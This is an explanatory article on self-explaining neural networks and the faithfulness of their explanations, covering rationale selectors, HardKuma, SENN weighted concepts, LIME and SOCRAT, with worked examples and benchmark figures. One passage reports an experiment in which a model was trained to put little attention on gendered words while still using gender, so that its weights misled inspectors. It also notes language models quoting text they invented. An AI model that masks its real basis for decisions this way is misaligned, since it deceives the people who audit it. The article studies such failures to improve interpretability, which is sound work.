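# Self-Explaining Models and the Faithfulness of Their Explanations: Rationales, Weighted Concepts and Causally Related Input-Output Groups

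## What is a self-explaining model, and when is its explanation faithful?

A self-explaining model is a machine-learning model designed to produce an explanation as a step in making its prediction. Most neural networks instead turn an input into an output through a long series of calculations on numbers that mean nothing to a human reader. To explain such a network's output, people have to apply a separate method after it is built, and the result is called a *post-hoc explanation*. Both kinds of explanation can misdescribe the model. An explanation's *faithfulness* is how accurately it describes what the model did to reach its prediction.

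Faithfulness can matter to people who never see the model. In the United States, a creditor who rejects a loan application must tell the applicant the principal reasons, and some researchers have proposed using explanation algorithms to identify those reasons. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, argue that both the regulations and the purposes of the underlying law require the stated reasons to reflect the real basis of the model's decision.

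### Three explanations of one rating

*Rationalizing Neural Predictions* (Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola, 2016) reprints a customer's review of a beer with "a very pleasant ruby red-amber color with a relatively brilliant finish" and limited carbonation. The customer gave the beer's look five stars. Suppose a model predicts the same rating from the text. Three quite different explanations could accompany that prediction. The phrase in the first row below comes from the paper, and the numbers in the other rows are made up.

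| Explanation | Content | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Rationale | "a very pleasant ruby red-amber color" | One part of the model selects the phrase, and another part predicts the rating from that phrase alone. |
| Weighted concepts | appealing colour: 0.9 × 4.0 = 3.6<br>clarity: 0.8 × 2.0 = 1.6<br>weak carbonation: 0.4 × −0.5 = −0.2 | The model estimates how strongly each concept is present, multiplies by a weight, and adds the products to get 5.0. |
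| Word weights | pleasant: +0.9<br>brilliant: +0.5<br>limited: −0.3 | A separate program feeds the finished model many copies of the review with words missing, and works out the weights from the ratings that come back. |

A *rationale* is a part of the input, usually a few words, that serves as the reason for a prediction. Lei and colleagues trained a network to pick rationales that are short and that suffice, on their own, for nearly the same prediction as the full text. The weighted concepts follow the design of Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks*. In its simplest form, their model computes

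f(x) = θ₁(x)h₁(x) + θ₂(x)h₂(x) + … + θₖ(x)hₖ(x),

where hᵢ(x) measures how strongly concept i is present in the input x, and θᵢ(x) is the weight of that concept for that particular input. The concept values together with their weights form the explanation. The word weights are of the kind that LIME produces, a method that Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?* LIME fits a simple weighted sum to the model's responses and gives most influence to the altered copies that lie closest to the original.

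The first two models compute their ratings from their explanations, so they could not produce a rating without the selected phrase or the products of concepts and weights. The third model would have predicted five stars whether or not anyone ran LIME on it. LIME also treats the model as a *black box*, which means that it sends in inputs and records outputs without using the model's inner workings. Some other post-hoc methods do use them, for instance by computing gradients, which measure how much the output would change if each part of the input changed slightly.

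The form of an explanation does not show how it was produced. A program could highlight the words with the largest LIME weights, and the result would look just like a rationale from a self-explaining model. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, notes that highlights typically come from post-hoc techniques, which work on existing models without retraining.

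Researchers also define "self-explaining" differently. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks* (Camburu, 2020) counts any model whose architecture includes a module that generates explanations, including a network that produces its answer first and then a justification. *Towards Faithful Model Explanation in NLP* (Lyu, Apidianaki and Callison-Burch, 2022) points out that the answer of such a network does not depend on the justification, so the network has the same weakness as any post-hoc method. The stricter definition excludes it by requiring the prediction to pass through the explanation. *A Comprehensive Survey on Self-Interpretable Neural Networks* (Ji, Sun and colleagues, 2025) sorts the networks that meet this stricter definition into five families, according to whether the explanation consists of scores for parts of the input, transparent functions, concepts, comparisons with learned examples,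 or logical rules.

All three explanations of the beer rating are *local*, meaning that each concerns one prediction. A *global* explanation describes the whole model. One way to produce a global explanation is to train a small decision tree to imitate a large network and then read the tree. Ribeiro and colleagues warn that neither kind substitutes for the other, since a feature that matters across the data may not matter for a given input, and vice versa. Local explanations can still point to a general fault. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it reached 94% accuracy on held-out posts. LIME's explanation of a single prediction raised suspicion because it put weight on "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which come from message headers. A count over the training data then showed that the problem lay in the dataset,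 since "Posting" appeared in 22% of the examples and 99% of those belonged to the atheism class.

### Faithful and plausible

The header words look like poor reasons, but they were informative because the classifier did use them. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, an opinion paper that much later work takes as its starting point, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish *plausibility*, which is how convincing an explanation is to people, from *faithfulness*, which is how accurately it reflects the model's actual reasoning. An explanation can have either quality without the other.

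Lyu and colleagues illustrate the difference between faithfulness and plausibility with two extreme cases. The first is a printout of all the model's internal weights, which would be a perfectly faithful explanation but would convince nobody. The second is to ask people which words they would rely on themselves and present their answer as the model's reasons. This explanation would be as plausible as possible but unrelated to how the model works.

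There are less artificial cases of both kinds. *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult* (Feng, Wallace and colleagues, 2018) studied a network that answers questions about a paragraph of text. One paragraph described where two American football teams, the Panthers and the Broncos, had practised, and the question was "Where did the Broncos practice for the Super Bowl?" By the standard measure, "Broncos" was the least important word in the question. When the researchers deleted it, the network gave the same answer with about the same confidence, although the question no longer specified a team. A highlight that skips "Broncos" is therefore correct about the network, even though it looks absurd. Feng and colleagues attribute the problem to the model, not the explanation method. In another example, they reduced the question "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" to the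 single word "did", and the network's confidence in its original answer rose from 0.78 to 0.91.

Lyu and colleagues illustrate the opposite case with an experiment by Pruthi and colleagues on attention weights, the numbers many networks use to scale each input word's contribution. People often take these weights to measure each word's importance. Pruthi's team trained a model to put very little attention on words such as "he" and "she" while still using gender to make its predictions. The model would appear free of gender bias to a user who looked at the weights.

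A strange-looking explanation is therefore ambiguous evidence. If most of the weight in the beer review's explanation fell on "with" and "a", the model might be relying on those words because of some accident in its training data, or the weights might be wrong. Inspecting the explanation more closely cannot show which is true, so researchers have looked for tests that involve the model.

### What the tests assume

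Jacovi and Goldberg found that these tests relied on three mostly unstated assumptions, not on an agreed formal definition of faithfulness. They described the assumptions without endorsing them, and each has drawn objections.

The *model assumption* holds that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. If that is right, a method is unfaithful when it gives different explanations for two models with identical outputs. An explanation that can itself make predictions, such as a decision tree, is unfaithful when its predictions differ from the model's. Lyu and colleagues reject the assumption because different sorting algorithms return the same sorted list by different steps. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, gives the example of a model that uses age and criminal history, but not race, to predict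 whether a released prisoner will be arrested again. Because race correlates with both in the available data, a rule that predicts arrest from race could reproduce most of the model's outputs, but it would misdescribe how the model computes them. Matching a model's outputs therefore does little to show that an explanation is faithful, though a mismatch still counts against it.

Under the *prediction assumption*, a model makes similar decisions on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning is similar. Its explanation should therefore stay similar when the input changes slightly and the decision does not. If "nice" replaces "pleasant" in the beer review and the rating stays at five stars, the explanation should still point to the same sentence. Lyu and colleagues object that a model need not be this consistent. An image classifier might recognise one cat by the shape of its body and a nearly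 identical cat by its ears. An explanation that changed between the two pictures would then be accurate. With text, it is also hard to decide which inputs count as similar.

The *linearity assumption* is that some parts of the input matter more than others and that each part contributes independently. It justifies the most common kind of test, in which researchers delete the highlighted words to see whether the prediction changes, or keep only those words to see whether it stays the same. But words do not always contribute independently. In the sentence "This movie is mediocre, maybe even bad", deleting either "mediocre" or "bad" leaves a negative review, so removing one word at a time would make both seem unimportant.

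Large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots, fit all three assumptions even less well. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Plausible to Actionable* that such a model can answer the same prompt differently on different runs, that removing a comma can change its answer, and that it may answer from what it learned in training even after the relevant words are removed from the input.

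### Human approval and degrees of faithfulness

Although the formal tests are uncertain, Jacovi and Goldberg advise firmly against evaluating faithfulness by asking people whether an explanation seems right. People cannot judge whether an explanation matches the model's reasoning, because if they already understood the model they would not need the explanation. Their approval measures plausibility instead. For a similar reason, Jacovi and Goldberg rule out scoring explanations against human-provided correct answers. A good method should explain the model's mistakes as well as its successes, and correct answers bring in human ideas about what the model ought to have done.

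They extend the warning to a subtler measure: whether people make better decisions when given the explanations. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust predictions that come with sensible-looking highlights, and their decisions would improve, even though the highlights have no connection to how the model reached its predictions. Sun treats this practical benefit as a separate quality called *utility*, alongside faithfulness and plausibility.

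The explanations of self-explaining models also need to be checked for faithfulness. Rudin argues that inherently interpretable models provide explanations that are faithful to what they compute. Jacovi and Goldberg reply that "inherently interpretable" is itself a claim that needs checking, and they cite attention, which some researchers had regarded as inherently interpretable before others cast doubt on it. In the beer rating example, the design guarantees that the second part of the model received only the selected phrase, but not that the rating depended on the phrase's meaning. The rating might have depended on the number of selected words, for instance.

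Ribeiro and colleagues accepted that an explanation often cannot be completely faithful unless it is a complete description of the model. Rudin uses the same observation to argue against explaining black boxes at all. She argues that a perfect explanation would make the original model redundant, so any explanation that does not replace the model must be wrong somewhere. If an explanation agrees with the model 90% of the time, it is wrong 10% of the time, and a user who cannot tell when it is wrong has no good reason to trust it.

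Jacovi and Goldberg begin from the same premise but reach a different conclusion. Because an explanation simplifies the model, it will always differ from the model on some input, and a search for counterexamples will eventually rule out every method. They therefore propose treating faithfulness as a matter of degree. A method might be faithful enough for film reviews but not for question answering, or for some regions of the input space but not others. Measuring faithfulness by region partly answers Rudin, because a user who knew where the explanations fail could disregard them there. But this requires a trustworthy measure, which Jacovi and Goldberg left for the field to develop. Six years later, Shanklin and colleagues showed that three established measures can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. In their view, the general idea of faithfulness is sound but incomplete, and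 each measure therefore relies on further choices about what an explanation claims and which comparisons are relevant to that claim.

### Three meanings of "input-output pair"

A star rating is a single number, so an explanation of it only has to pick out parts of the input. When a model outputs text, as a translation system does, an explanation can also connect particular input words to particular output words. Discussions of such explanations use "input-output pair" for three different things, all of which occur in *A causal framework for explaining the predictions of black-box sequence-to-sequence models* (Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola, 2017), the paper that introduced the SOCRAT method.

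A translation model might translate "The beer is cold" into German as "Das Bier ist kalt". This sentence and its translation are the *example being explained*. To explain it, one might give the model a variation, "The soup is cold", and get back "Die Suppe ist kalt". This second pair consists of a *perturbation*, which is a changed version of the input, and the model's response. The article changed along with the noun, from "Das" to "Die", so the English word "beer" seems to be responsible for both "Das" and "Bier". The pair {beer} and {Das, Bier} is an *input-output group*, a set of input tokens (words or pieces of words) together with the output tokens they appear to have caused. The method uses the first two kinds of pair to find these groups, and only the groups are its explanation.

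SOCRAT is a post-hoc, black-box method that finds its groups by querying a finished model, without access to its inner workings. It is easy to mistake for a self-explaining model because Jaakkola co-wrote the papers on rationales, SOCRAT and weighted concepts, and Alvarez-Melis was the first author of the last two.

Methods that return causally related groups of input and output tokens have mostly been post-hoc, while self-explaining models mostly return rationales or concepts. Lyu and colleagues classify all methods that alter an input and observe the output as post-hoc. More recent tools for generated text, such as the *Inseq* (2023) toolkit and the method in *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025), also start from an existing language model, but they focus on measuring how much each part of the input influenced the output rather than sorting tokens into groups. The definitions would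 allow a self-explaining model that returns causally related groups. But SOCRAT infers causal links from many altered inputs and their outputs, which anyone who can query a finished model can collect without redesigning it.

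## How does a model learn to select the words behind its prediction?

A model that returns rationales has to learn both to choose words and to predict from them, but its training data usually covers only prediction. The beer data pairs each review with star ratings but doesn't mark the words that justify them. Lei and colleagues got around this by training two networks together, penalising the pair for wrong predictions and for long or scattered selections. Most later rationale models keep this arrangement.

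### Two networks

The *selector*, which Lei and colleagues call the generator, chooses the words. The *predictor*, which they call the encoder, receives those words and outputs the rating.

The selector computes a probability for each word in the text. A random draw then turns each probability into a decision zₜ, which is 1 if word t enters the rationale and 0 otherwise. For the text "Pours with lovely amber colour", the selection 00111 gives the rationale "lovely amber colour".

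The selector computes its probabilities with a recurrent network, which processes a text one word at a time and keeps a running summary. The network processes the text once from left to right and once from right to left, so each word's probability depends on everything before and after it. The word "light" can therefore get a high probability in a sentence about colour and a low one in a sentence about body.

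In the simpler version of the selector, the draws are independent once the text is given:

p(z | x) = p(z₁ | x) × p(z₂ | x) × … × p(zₙ | x).

This selector cannot make its decision on "amber" depend on whether "lovely" is already in the rationale, and it cannot avoid picking the same word twice. The sequential version decides on each word in order, so each probability becomes p(zₜ | x, z₁, …, zₜ₋₁), and an extra recurrent layer tracks the selections so far.

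The predictor is another recurrent network. It processes only the selected words and converts its final state into a rating between 0 and 1, because Lei and colleagues rescaled the five-star ratings to that range.

### The cost of a selection

Training minimises the following cost for each review:

cost = (predicted rating − true rating)² + λ₁ × (words selected) + λ₂ × (switches).

A switch is a place where a selected word stands next to an unselected one. For the beer reviews, Lei and colleagues tried values of λ₁ from 0.0002 to 0.0004 and set λ₂ to twice λ₁. With λ₁ = 0.0003 and λ₂ = 0.0006, two selections of three words from the five-word text have quite different penalties:

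| Selection | Words kept | Length penalty | Switch penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 00111 | lovely amber colour | 3 × 0.0003 | 1 × 0.0006 | 0.0015 |
| 10101 | Pours … lovely … colour | 3 × 0.0003 | 4 × 0.0006 | 0.0033 |

The scattered words would have to reduce the squared error by more than 0.0018 to be worth choosing. That is about a fifth of the average squared error of a predictor that received whole reviews, which was about 0.009. The model therefore selects phrases unless isolated words predict much better.

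Without the length penalty, the selector could choose the entire review, which would make the model an ordinary text classifier. With λ₁ = 0.0003, selecting all 145 words of an average review adds a penalty of 0.0435, about five times the average error just mentioned.

The error term rewards *sufficiency*, meaning that the rationale alone supports the same prediction as the whole input. It does so indirectly, because it compares the prediction with the customer's rating rather than with the output of another model given the full review. There is therefore no separate model for the rationale to explain. The loss also has no term for *comprehensiveness*, the property that little evidence is left outside the rationale. If a reviewer praises the colour twice, the rationale with the lowest loss may contain only one of the two phrases. Later researchers added a third network to deal with the evidence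 left behind.

### Learning from sampled selections

Neural networks normally learn by gradient descent. The training program computes how the loss would change if each parameter changed slightly, and moves every parameter in the direction that lowers the loss. This does not work directly for the selector, because a word is either in the rationale or out of it. Raising a word's selection probability from 0.60 to 0.61 usually does not change which words are drawn, so the predictor's error stays the same.

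The *expected* loss, which is the average loss over all possible selections weighted by their probabilities, does change smoothly. But a text of n words has 2ⁿ possible selections. For 145 words, that is more than 10⁴³, too many terms for any computer to add up.

Lei and colleagues rewrote the gradient so that a few sampled selections are enough. Let θ stand for the selector's parameters. The cost of a particular selection z does not depend on θ, although its probability does, so the gradient of the expected cost is

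Σ cost(z) × ∂p(z | x)/∂θ,

where the sum runs over all selections. The derivative of log p equals the derivative of p divided by p. Substituting p × ∂log p/∂θ for ∂p/∂θ gives

Σ p(z | x) × cost(z) × ∂log p(z | x)/∂θ.

The gradient of the expected cost with respect to the selector's parameters θ is the average of cost(z) × ∂log p(z | x)/∂θ over selections z drawn from the selector. The training program can estimate this gradient by drawing a few selections and taking the mean. This technique is a form of REINFORCE, a reinforcement learning method that Williams published in 1992. For the predictor's parameters, the program averages the ordinary gradients of the cost over sampled selections.

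A made-up example with one word shows why the estimate works and why it is noisy. Suppose the selector keeps the word with probability 0.5, and the loss is 0.2 with the word and 0.6 without it. The selector's parameter is a score, which a standard S-shaped (sigmoid) function converts into that probability. At 0.5, the derivative of the draw's log-probability with respect to the score is +0.5 if the draw keeps the word and −0.5 if it drops the word. A draw that keeps the word gives a gradient of 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1, and a draw that drops it gives 0.6 × (−0.5) = −0.3. The average is −0.1, so gradient descent raises the score and makes the selector more likely to keep the useful word. The estimate is noisy because the draws that keep the word, about half of them, would each lower the score if used alone.

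In a real review, 145 words share one training loss, so a word that made no difference gets the same credit or blame as the word that settled the rating. *Learn from A Rationalist* (Dai and Goebel, 2026) cites the resulting high variance as a weakness of the original training method. It also describes a "chicken and egg" problem, in which the selector learns which words matter from the predictor's errors, while the predictor can learn only from the words the selector passes on. The learning curves in the 2016 paper fit this description. Early in training, both versions of the selector mostly picked words from the wrong sentences, and improved only after several passes through the data. The sequential version generally learned faster, but the two ended with similar results.

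### A differentiable selector

*Interpretable Neural Predictions with Differentiable Binary Variables* (Bastings, Aziz and Titov, 2019) removed the need for REINFORCE. Instead of making a yes-or-no decision, its selector gives each word a number from 0 to 1, often exactly 0 or 1. The model multiplies the word's vector (the list of numbers that represents the word) by this number before the predictor receives it, so a 0 erases the word and a 1 leaves it unchanged.

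For each word, the selector outputs two positive numbers, a and b, which set the shape of a probability distribution. The model then takes three steps:

1. It draws a random number u between 0 and 1 and computes k = (1 − (1 − u)^(1/b))^(1/a), which also lies between 0 and 1. The result follows what statisticians call a Kumaraswamy distribution.
2. It stretches the range, for example to run from −0.1 to 1.1, by computing t = −0.1 + 1.2k.
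3. It replaces any t below 0 with 0 and any t above 1 with 1.

With a = b = 0.5, a draw of u = 0.1 gives t ≈ −0.06, which is clipped to 0. A draw of 0.5 gives 0.575, which is left unchanged, and a draw of 0.9 gives t ≈ 1.08, which is clipped to 1. Over many draws, about 16% of the results are exactly 0 and 21% are exactly 1. Bastings and colleagues call the distribution of these results HardKuma.

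All the randomness comes from u, which does not depend on the network. Once u is fixed, the word's number depends only on a and b, and when it falls between 0 and 1, it changes smoothly with them. We can then use ordinary calculus to trace the prediction error back to the individual word, whereas REINFORCE uses only one total loss for the whole selection.

The distribution also makes length easier to control. A formula gives the probability that a word's number is exactly 0, so the expected length of the rationale is a smooth function of the selector's parameters. Bastings and colleagues set a target for the share of words selected and let the training program adjust the penalty weight until the model met that target. Lei and colleagues had to try several fixed values of λ₁ and see how much text the model selected with each one.

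In exchange, the boundary of the rationale becomes less sharp. When the trained model makes a prediction, it uses the most likely of three outcomes for each word: 0, 1 or a value in between. A word with an in-between value reaches the predictor at partial strength, but a plain highlight would not distinguish it from a word that passed in full.

### Testing on beer reviews

The reviews come from the website BeerAdvocate, where users rate a beer's appearance, smell, palate and taste separately and also give an overall score. McAuley and colleagues assembled about 1.5 million of them in 2012. The ratings correlate with one another at 63.5% on average, since people who like a beer's taste tend to like its appearance too. A model trained on all the reviews could therefore predict the appearance rating from praise of the taste. To prevent this, Lei and colleagues built a separate training set of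 80,000 to 90,000 reviews for each aspect, choosing reviews in which the other ratings were poor predictors of that aspect. They left out taste because its correlation with the overall score stayed above 50%.

The models learned only from texts and ratings. The researchers tested them on 994 reviews in which people had labelled each sentence with the aspects it discusses. They measured *precision*, the percentage of selected words that lie in a sentence about the right aspect. Bastings and colleagues later repeated the experiment with HardKuma. In the table, every method selects 13% or 14% of the words for appearance and 7% for smell and palate.

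| Method | Appearance | Smell | Palate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words with the highest attention weights | 80.6% | 88.4% | 65.3% |
| Sampled selector, independent | 94.8% | 93.8% | 79.3% |
| Sampled selector, sequential | 96.3% | 95.1% | 80.2% |
| HardKuma selector | 98.1% | 96.8% | 89.8% |

A linear classifier that weighs single words and word pairs reached only 38.3%, 21.6% and 24.9%. Making the selector sequential added little more than a point. HardKuma's gain of more than nine points on palate probably comes from its new selector, because Bastings and colleagues got almost the original figures when they rebuilt the sampled model.

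These precisions measure agreement with human annotation, and the measure is lenient. The labels mark the topic of a sentence, not the reason for a rating, so a comma in a sentence about colour counts as a correct selection. Omitting half of the relevant praise from a rationale does not lower its precision. The results show that the selector can find the right part of a review without being told where it is. This is evidence that the rationales are plausible, but it does not show which of the selected words determined the rating.

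Like Jacovi and Goldberg, Dai and Goebel object to scoring rationales against human highlights. If biased training data leads a model to predict cancer from the hospital's name on a radiology report, a rationale that contains the name correctly describes the model, although no doctor would highlight it. Dai and Goebel prefer to fix the share of words a model may use and then measure its accuracy.

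Models with nearly the same accuracy can select very different words. *Hopfield-Fenchel-Young Networks* (Santos, Niculae and colleagues, 2024) reprints results from Guerreiro and Martins, who trained each of several rationale models five times with different random starting points. On the beer data, HardKuma's squared error varied only between 0.016 and 0.020, but the overlap between its rationales and the human ones ranged from 0.00 to 0.90, with an average of 0.37. (The overlap is an F1 score, which combines precision with the share of human-marked words that the model found, so it is not comparable with the precisions in the table.) Selectors that replace the random draws with a deterministic choice, limited to a fixed number of words and favouring adjacent ones, were more consistent. The overlap for one of them, SPECTRA, stayed between 0.56 and 0.68.

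Restricting the predictor to a rationale lowers its accuracy, but often not by much. *Learning with Latent Structures in Natural Language Processing*, a 2022 survey, describes the 2016 results as similar to those with full text, though the rationales kept at most 30% of the text in most cases. The loss was larger when Bastings and colleagues sorted sentences from film reviews into five grades of sentiment. A model with the full text got 47.4% right, HardKuma got 45.8% with about 40% of the words, and the sampled selector got 42.2%.

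### Finding similar questions

Lei and colleagues ran a second experiment that did not depend on human highlights. Users of the forum AskUbuntu often post questions that others have already asked. The posts typically have a short title and a long body full of incidental detail. The task was to rank 20 candidate questions by similarity to a new one. The predictor turned the selected words of each question into a vector, and the model compared the vectors. If the selector had kept the words that matter, the ranking should be about as good as one based on the full text, or better.

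The measure was mean average precision, which is higher when the truly similar questions rank nearer the top and has a maximum of 100. On the test questions, full bodies scored 53.0 and titles alone scored 60.0. The sequential selector scored 54.6 with 11.6% of the words and 55.6 with 32.8%. The independent selector scored 52.6 with about 20% of the words, no better than the full bodies.

The selector therefore removed some distracting text, but its rationales still fell well short of titles written by people. Some rationales contained error messages, which help to identify two reports of the same fault. Titles usually omit error messages, so comparing the rationales with titles would have counted these selections as mistakes.

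### What reaches the predictor

The main advantage of this design over a post-hoc highlight is a guarantee that unselected words do not contribute to the prediction. Liu, Niu and colleagues (2025) call this guarantee "certification of exclusion" in *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization*. If the appearance model's rationale is "a very pleasant ruby red-amber color", its predictor did not receive the sentence about caramel aromas. LIME gives no such guarantee for a word with a weight of zero, because the model received that word too.

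The guarantee covers only the predictor. The selector processes the entire review, so a word outside the rationale can still affect which words it selects. In the worst case, the pattern of selection itself conveys the rating, a failure known as *encoding*.

The selected words as a whole were responsible for the classification, in the sense that the predictor had nothing else to work with, but some of them may not have contributed. Some descriptions of the design don't make this distinction. *Rationalizing Transformer Predictions via End-To-End Differentiable Self-Training* (2025), for example, states that the restriction ensures that the selected words were responsible for the classification. The predictor might have relied on "pleasant" and ignored "ruby", or treated "red-amber" as a sign of a popular style of beer, and the rationale would look the same. The predictor is itself a neural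 network, with about 323,000 parameters in the 2016 experiments, so learning how it combines the words would require a post-hoc method. The selector is just as opaque, since its output shows which words it chose and with what probability, but not why.

### Extractors built on newer language models

Models still use the two-network design, but the training method has changed. Dai and Goebel report that Gumbel-Softmax has become the standard technique. The selector gives each word one score for keeping it and another for dropping it, the program adds random noise to both, and the higher score wins. In Dai and Goebel's version, the predictor receives the word either in full or not at all. To compute gradients, the program treats the decision as a smooth blend of the two options, so the gradients are approximate, but they are less noisy than those of REINFORCE. A "temperature" sets how smooth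 the blend is, and Dai and Goebel lower it from 5 to 0.1 during training so that the blend gradually approaches a choice of one option.

*Breaking Free from MMI* (2025) describes the usual selector as deciding on each token independently, so the sequential version of 2016 is no longer the norm. Liu and colleagues still use the same penalty for switching between selected and unselected words. Their length penalty now measures how far the share of selected words is from a target, much like the target that Bastings and colleagues introduced.

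Using a stronger language model can make the rationales worse. In *Boosting Explainability through Selective Rationalization in Pre-trained Language Models*, Yuan, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained the original framework on beer aroma with different networks inside. With a small recurrent network, the rationales had an F1 overlap of 41.8 (out of 100) with human annotations. With BERT, a much larger language model pretrained on a large amount of text, the overlap fell to 32.0. Yuan and colleagues attribute the drop to how BERT mixes information between words. Each layer adds context from the rest of the sentence to every word's vector, and by the last layer the vectors are so alike that the selector has trouble telling evidence from irrelevant words. Their remedy uses BERT's earlier layers as the selector and its later layers as the predictor, and discards irrelevant words along the way.

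Dai and Goebel got a much more favourable result from BERT by their preferred measure. On IMDB film reviews, a BERT-based model classified 91.2% correctly from about 10% of the text, compared with 91.4% from the full text. The two findings are compatible because they concern different datasets and a model can predict well from words that people would not have marked. Smaller versions of BERT lost more accuracy, and Dai and Goebel recovered it by training them to imitate the larger model's selections and predictions. The smallest version's accuracy rose from 86.3% to 89.2%, above the 87.7% it achieved with full reviews. Short rationales work less well for harder tasks. When the researchers sorted images into 20 classes and gave the predictor only 15% of each image, the accuracy of even their largest model fell from 94.7% to 83.0%.

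Large language models can produce highlights without a selector. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B, an open model that is small by the standards of 2026, to output a label followed by a quotation from the review. They compared its quotations with the rationales of a small recurrent extractor trained by their own improved method, which selected about 10% of each text. The figures are F1 overlaps with human annotations:

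| Dataset | Fine-tuned Llama | Small extractor |
|---|---|---|
| Beer appearance | 60.2 | 57.8 |
| Beer aroma | 59.8 | 66.6 |
| Beer palate | 50.4 | 62.0 |
| Hotel location | 46.8 | 51.7 |
| Hotel service | 53.3 | 47.1 |
| Hotel cleanliness | 39.9 | 36.4 |

Neither is clearly better at finding the words that people mark. They differ more in what their highlights guarantee. Llama has the whole review when it outputs the label and quotes from it only afterwards, so the label can depend on words it doesn't quote. Llama therefore doesn't meet the strict definition of a self-explaining model.

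Other researchers use large models to produce the human-style highlights that Lei and colleagues did without. *Extractive Fact Decomposition for Interpretable Natural Language Inference in one Forward Pass* (2025) describes creating synthetic rationales by prompting models such as Qwen2.5-32B to mark the passages that support a statement. A selector trained on such highlights learns to pick the words another model marked as evidence, which may not be the words its own predictor needs.

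*Guaranteeing Faithful Evidence Extraction in Speculative Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) points out that a language model can imitate the format of a citation while inventing the quoted text, because it generates the quotation word by word instead of copying it. The paper proposes constraining the model's output so that quoted evidence matches the source document exactly. "Faithful" here means true to the document, so even with an exact quotation, the model may still have based its answer on something else.

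## How can a neural network be built to explain itself through weighted concepts?

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola criticize the model of Lei and colleagues because its rationales show which words reached the predictor but not how the predictor combined them. In their own design, the *self-explaining neural network* (SENN), the last step is a sum that a person can check. Neural networks still compute the numbers in that sum, so the sum explains the prediction only to the extent that those numbers are meaningful.

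### From linear regression to SENN

Linear regression predicts an output from measured quantities x₁ to xₙ:

f(x) = θ₀ + θ₁x₁ + θ₂x₂ + … + θₙxₙ.

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola give three reasons why people can interpret this model. Each x is an observed feature, each coefficient θ gives the direction and size of a feature's effect, and the effects add up without mixing. But the formula is too simple for most images and texts, so they generalise it in three steps.

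First, they replace each fixed coefficient with θᵢ(x), which a neural network computes for every input. An extra bedroom could then add more to the predicted price of a house in a city than in a village. But if the coefficients can vary without limit, the explanation is worthless. For any function F(x), however complicated, the network could set θ₁(x) = F(x)/x₁ and every other coefficient to zero. As long as x₁ is not zero, the weighted sum would equal F(x) exactly, and the explanation would attribute the whole prediction to the first feature. The coefficients therefore need a constraint that stops them from changing much between similar inputs.

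The second step replaces raw inputs with concepts, h(x). A single pixel means little to a doctor, who judges a possible tumour by features such as how irregular or elongated the tissue is. Experts can supply such concepts, or the model can learn its own.

The third step allows other ways of combining the terms than plain addition:

f(x) = g(θ₁(x)h₁(x), …, θₖ(x)hₖ(x)).

A model of this form is self-explaining, by their definition, if it meets five conditions:

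| Condition | What it protects |
|---|---|
| g is monotone and splits into separate functions, one per term, that add up. | A reader can consider each concept's effect apart from the others. |
| g never falls when one of its terms rises. | A positive contribution always counts in favour of the output. |
| Near any given input, the coefficients change by at most a constant times the change in the concepts. | Similar inputs get similar coefficients. |
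| Each hᵢ(x) is an interpretable representation of the input. | People know what the numbers measure. |
| k is small. | A person can take in the whole explanation. |

The third condition is *stability*, which means that similar inputs receive similar explanations. Formally, for every input x₀ there must be a distance δ and a constant L such that ‖θ(x) − θ(x₀)‖ ≤ L‖h(x) − h(x₀)‖ whenever x lies within δ of x₀. The double bars stand for the length of a vector.

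In the experiments g is always a plain sum, and the network computes a separate set of coefficients for each class it can predict.

### Making the coefficients behave like slopes

The choice of g settles the first two conditions, and the last two depend on the designer's judgement. Stability has to come from training. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola add a penalty to the training loss:

‖∇f(x) − θ(x)ᵀJ(x)‖.

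Here ∇f(x) lists how fast the output changes with each input, and J(x) lists how fast each concept changes with each input. If the coefficients were constants, the chain rule would make the two quantities compared in the penalty equal. The penalty therefore pushes each coefficient towards the rate at which the output changes with its concept.

The function f(x) = x² shows why this matters. It fits the SENN form with h(x) = x and θ(x) = x. At x = 3, the explanation gives a concept value of 3 and a coefficient of 3, whose product is the correct output, 9. The true slope there is 6, and raising x by 0.1 raises the output by 0.61. A reader who treats the coefficient as the slope would expect a rise of only 0.3. Half of the true slope comes from the change in x and half from the change in the coefficient, which the explanation leaves out. The penalty at this point is 6 − 3 = 3. The stability condition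 alone would not rule out this mismatch, because the coefficient and the concept change by equal amounts, which satisfies the condition with L = 1.

The penalty also restricts what the model can compute. Suppose that the concepts are the raw inputs and that there is no offset θ₀. Then J(x) drops out, and a penalty of exactly zero means that θ(x) = ∇f(x). Substituting this into f(x) = θ(x) · x gives

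f(x) = ∇f(x) · x.

With one input, the only solutions are straight lines through zero, which may have different slopes on the two sides. The function x² fails because the right-hand side would be 2x². With several inputs, the equation requires the output to double whenever all the inputs double. The distance √(x₁² + x₂²) satisfies this, but the product x₁x₂ fails because it quadruples. If the function must also be smooth at zero, only linear regression without an offset remains. In practice, training multiplies the penalty by a number λ and adds it to the prediction error, so the trained model can deviate from the equation where that improves accuracy.

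Even a zero penalty does not guarantee stable explanations, because changes in the coefficients can cancel out. If two concepts always have the same value, raising one coefficient by 5 and lowering the other by 5 makes the explanation look very different but leaves the output and the penalty the same. Ji and colleagues list later networks that constrain the weights in other ways, such as requiring them to be non-negative and sum to one, or limiting their total size.

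### Learning the concepts

When no expert supplies the concepts, SENN learns them along with the rest of the model. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola want the learned concepts to preserve the relevant information, overlap little, and have meanings that people grasp immediately, and they use a different technique for each aim.

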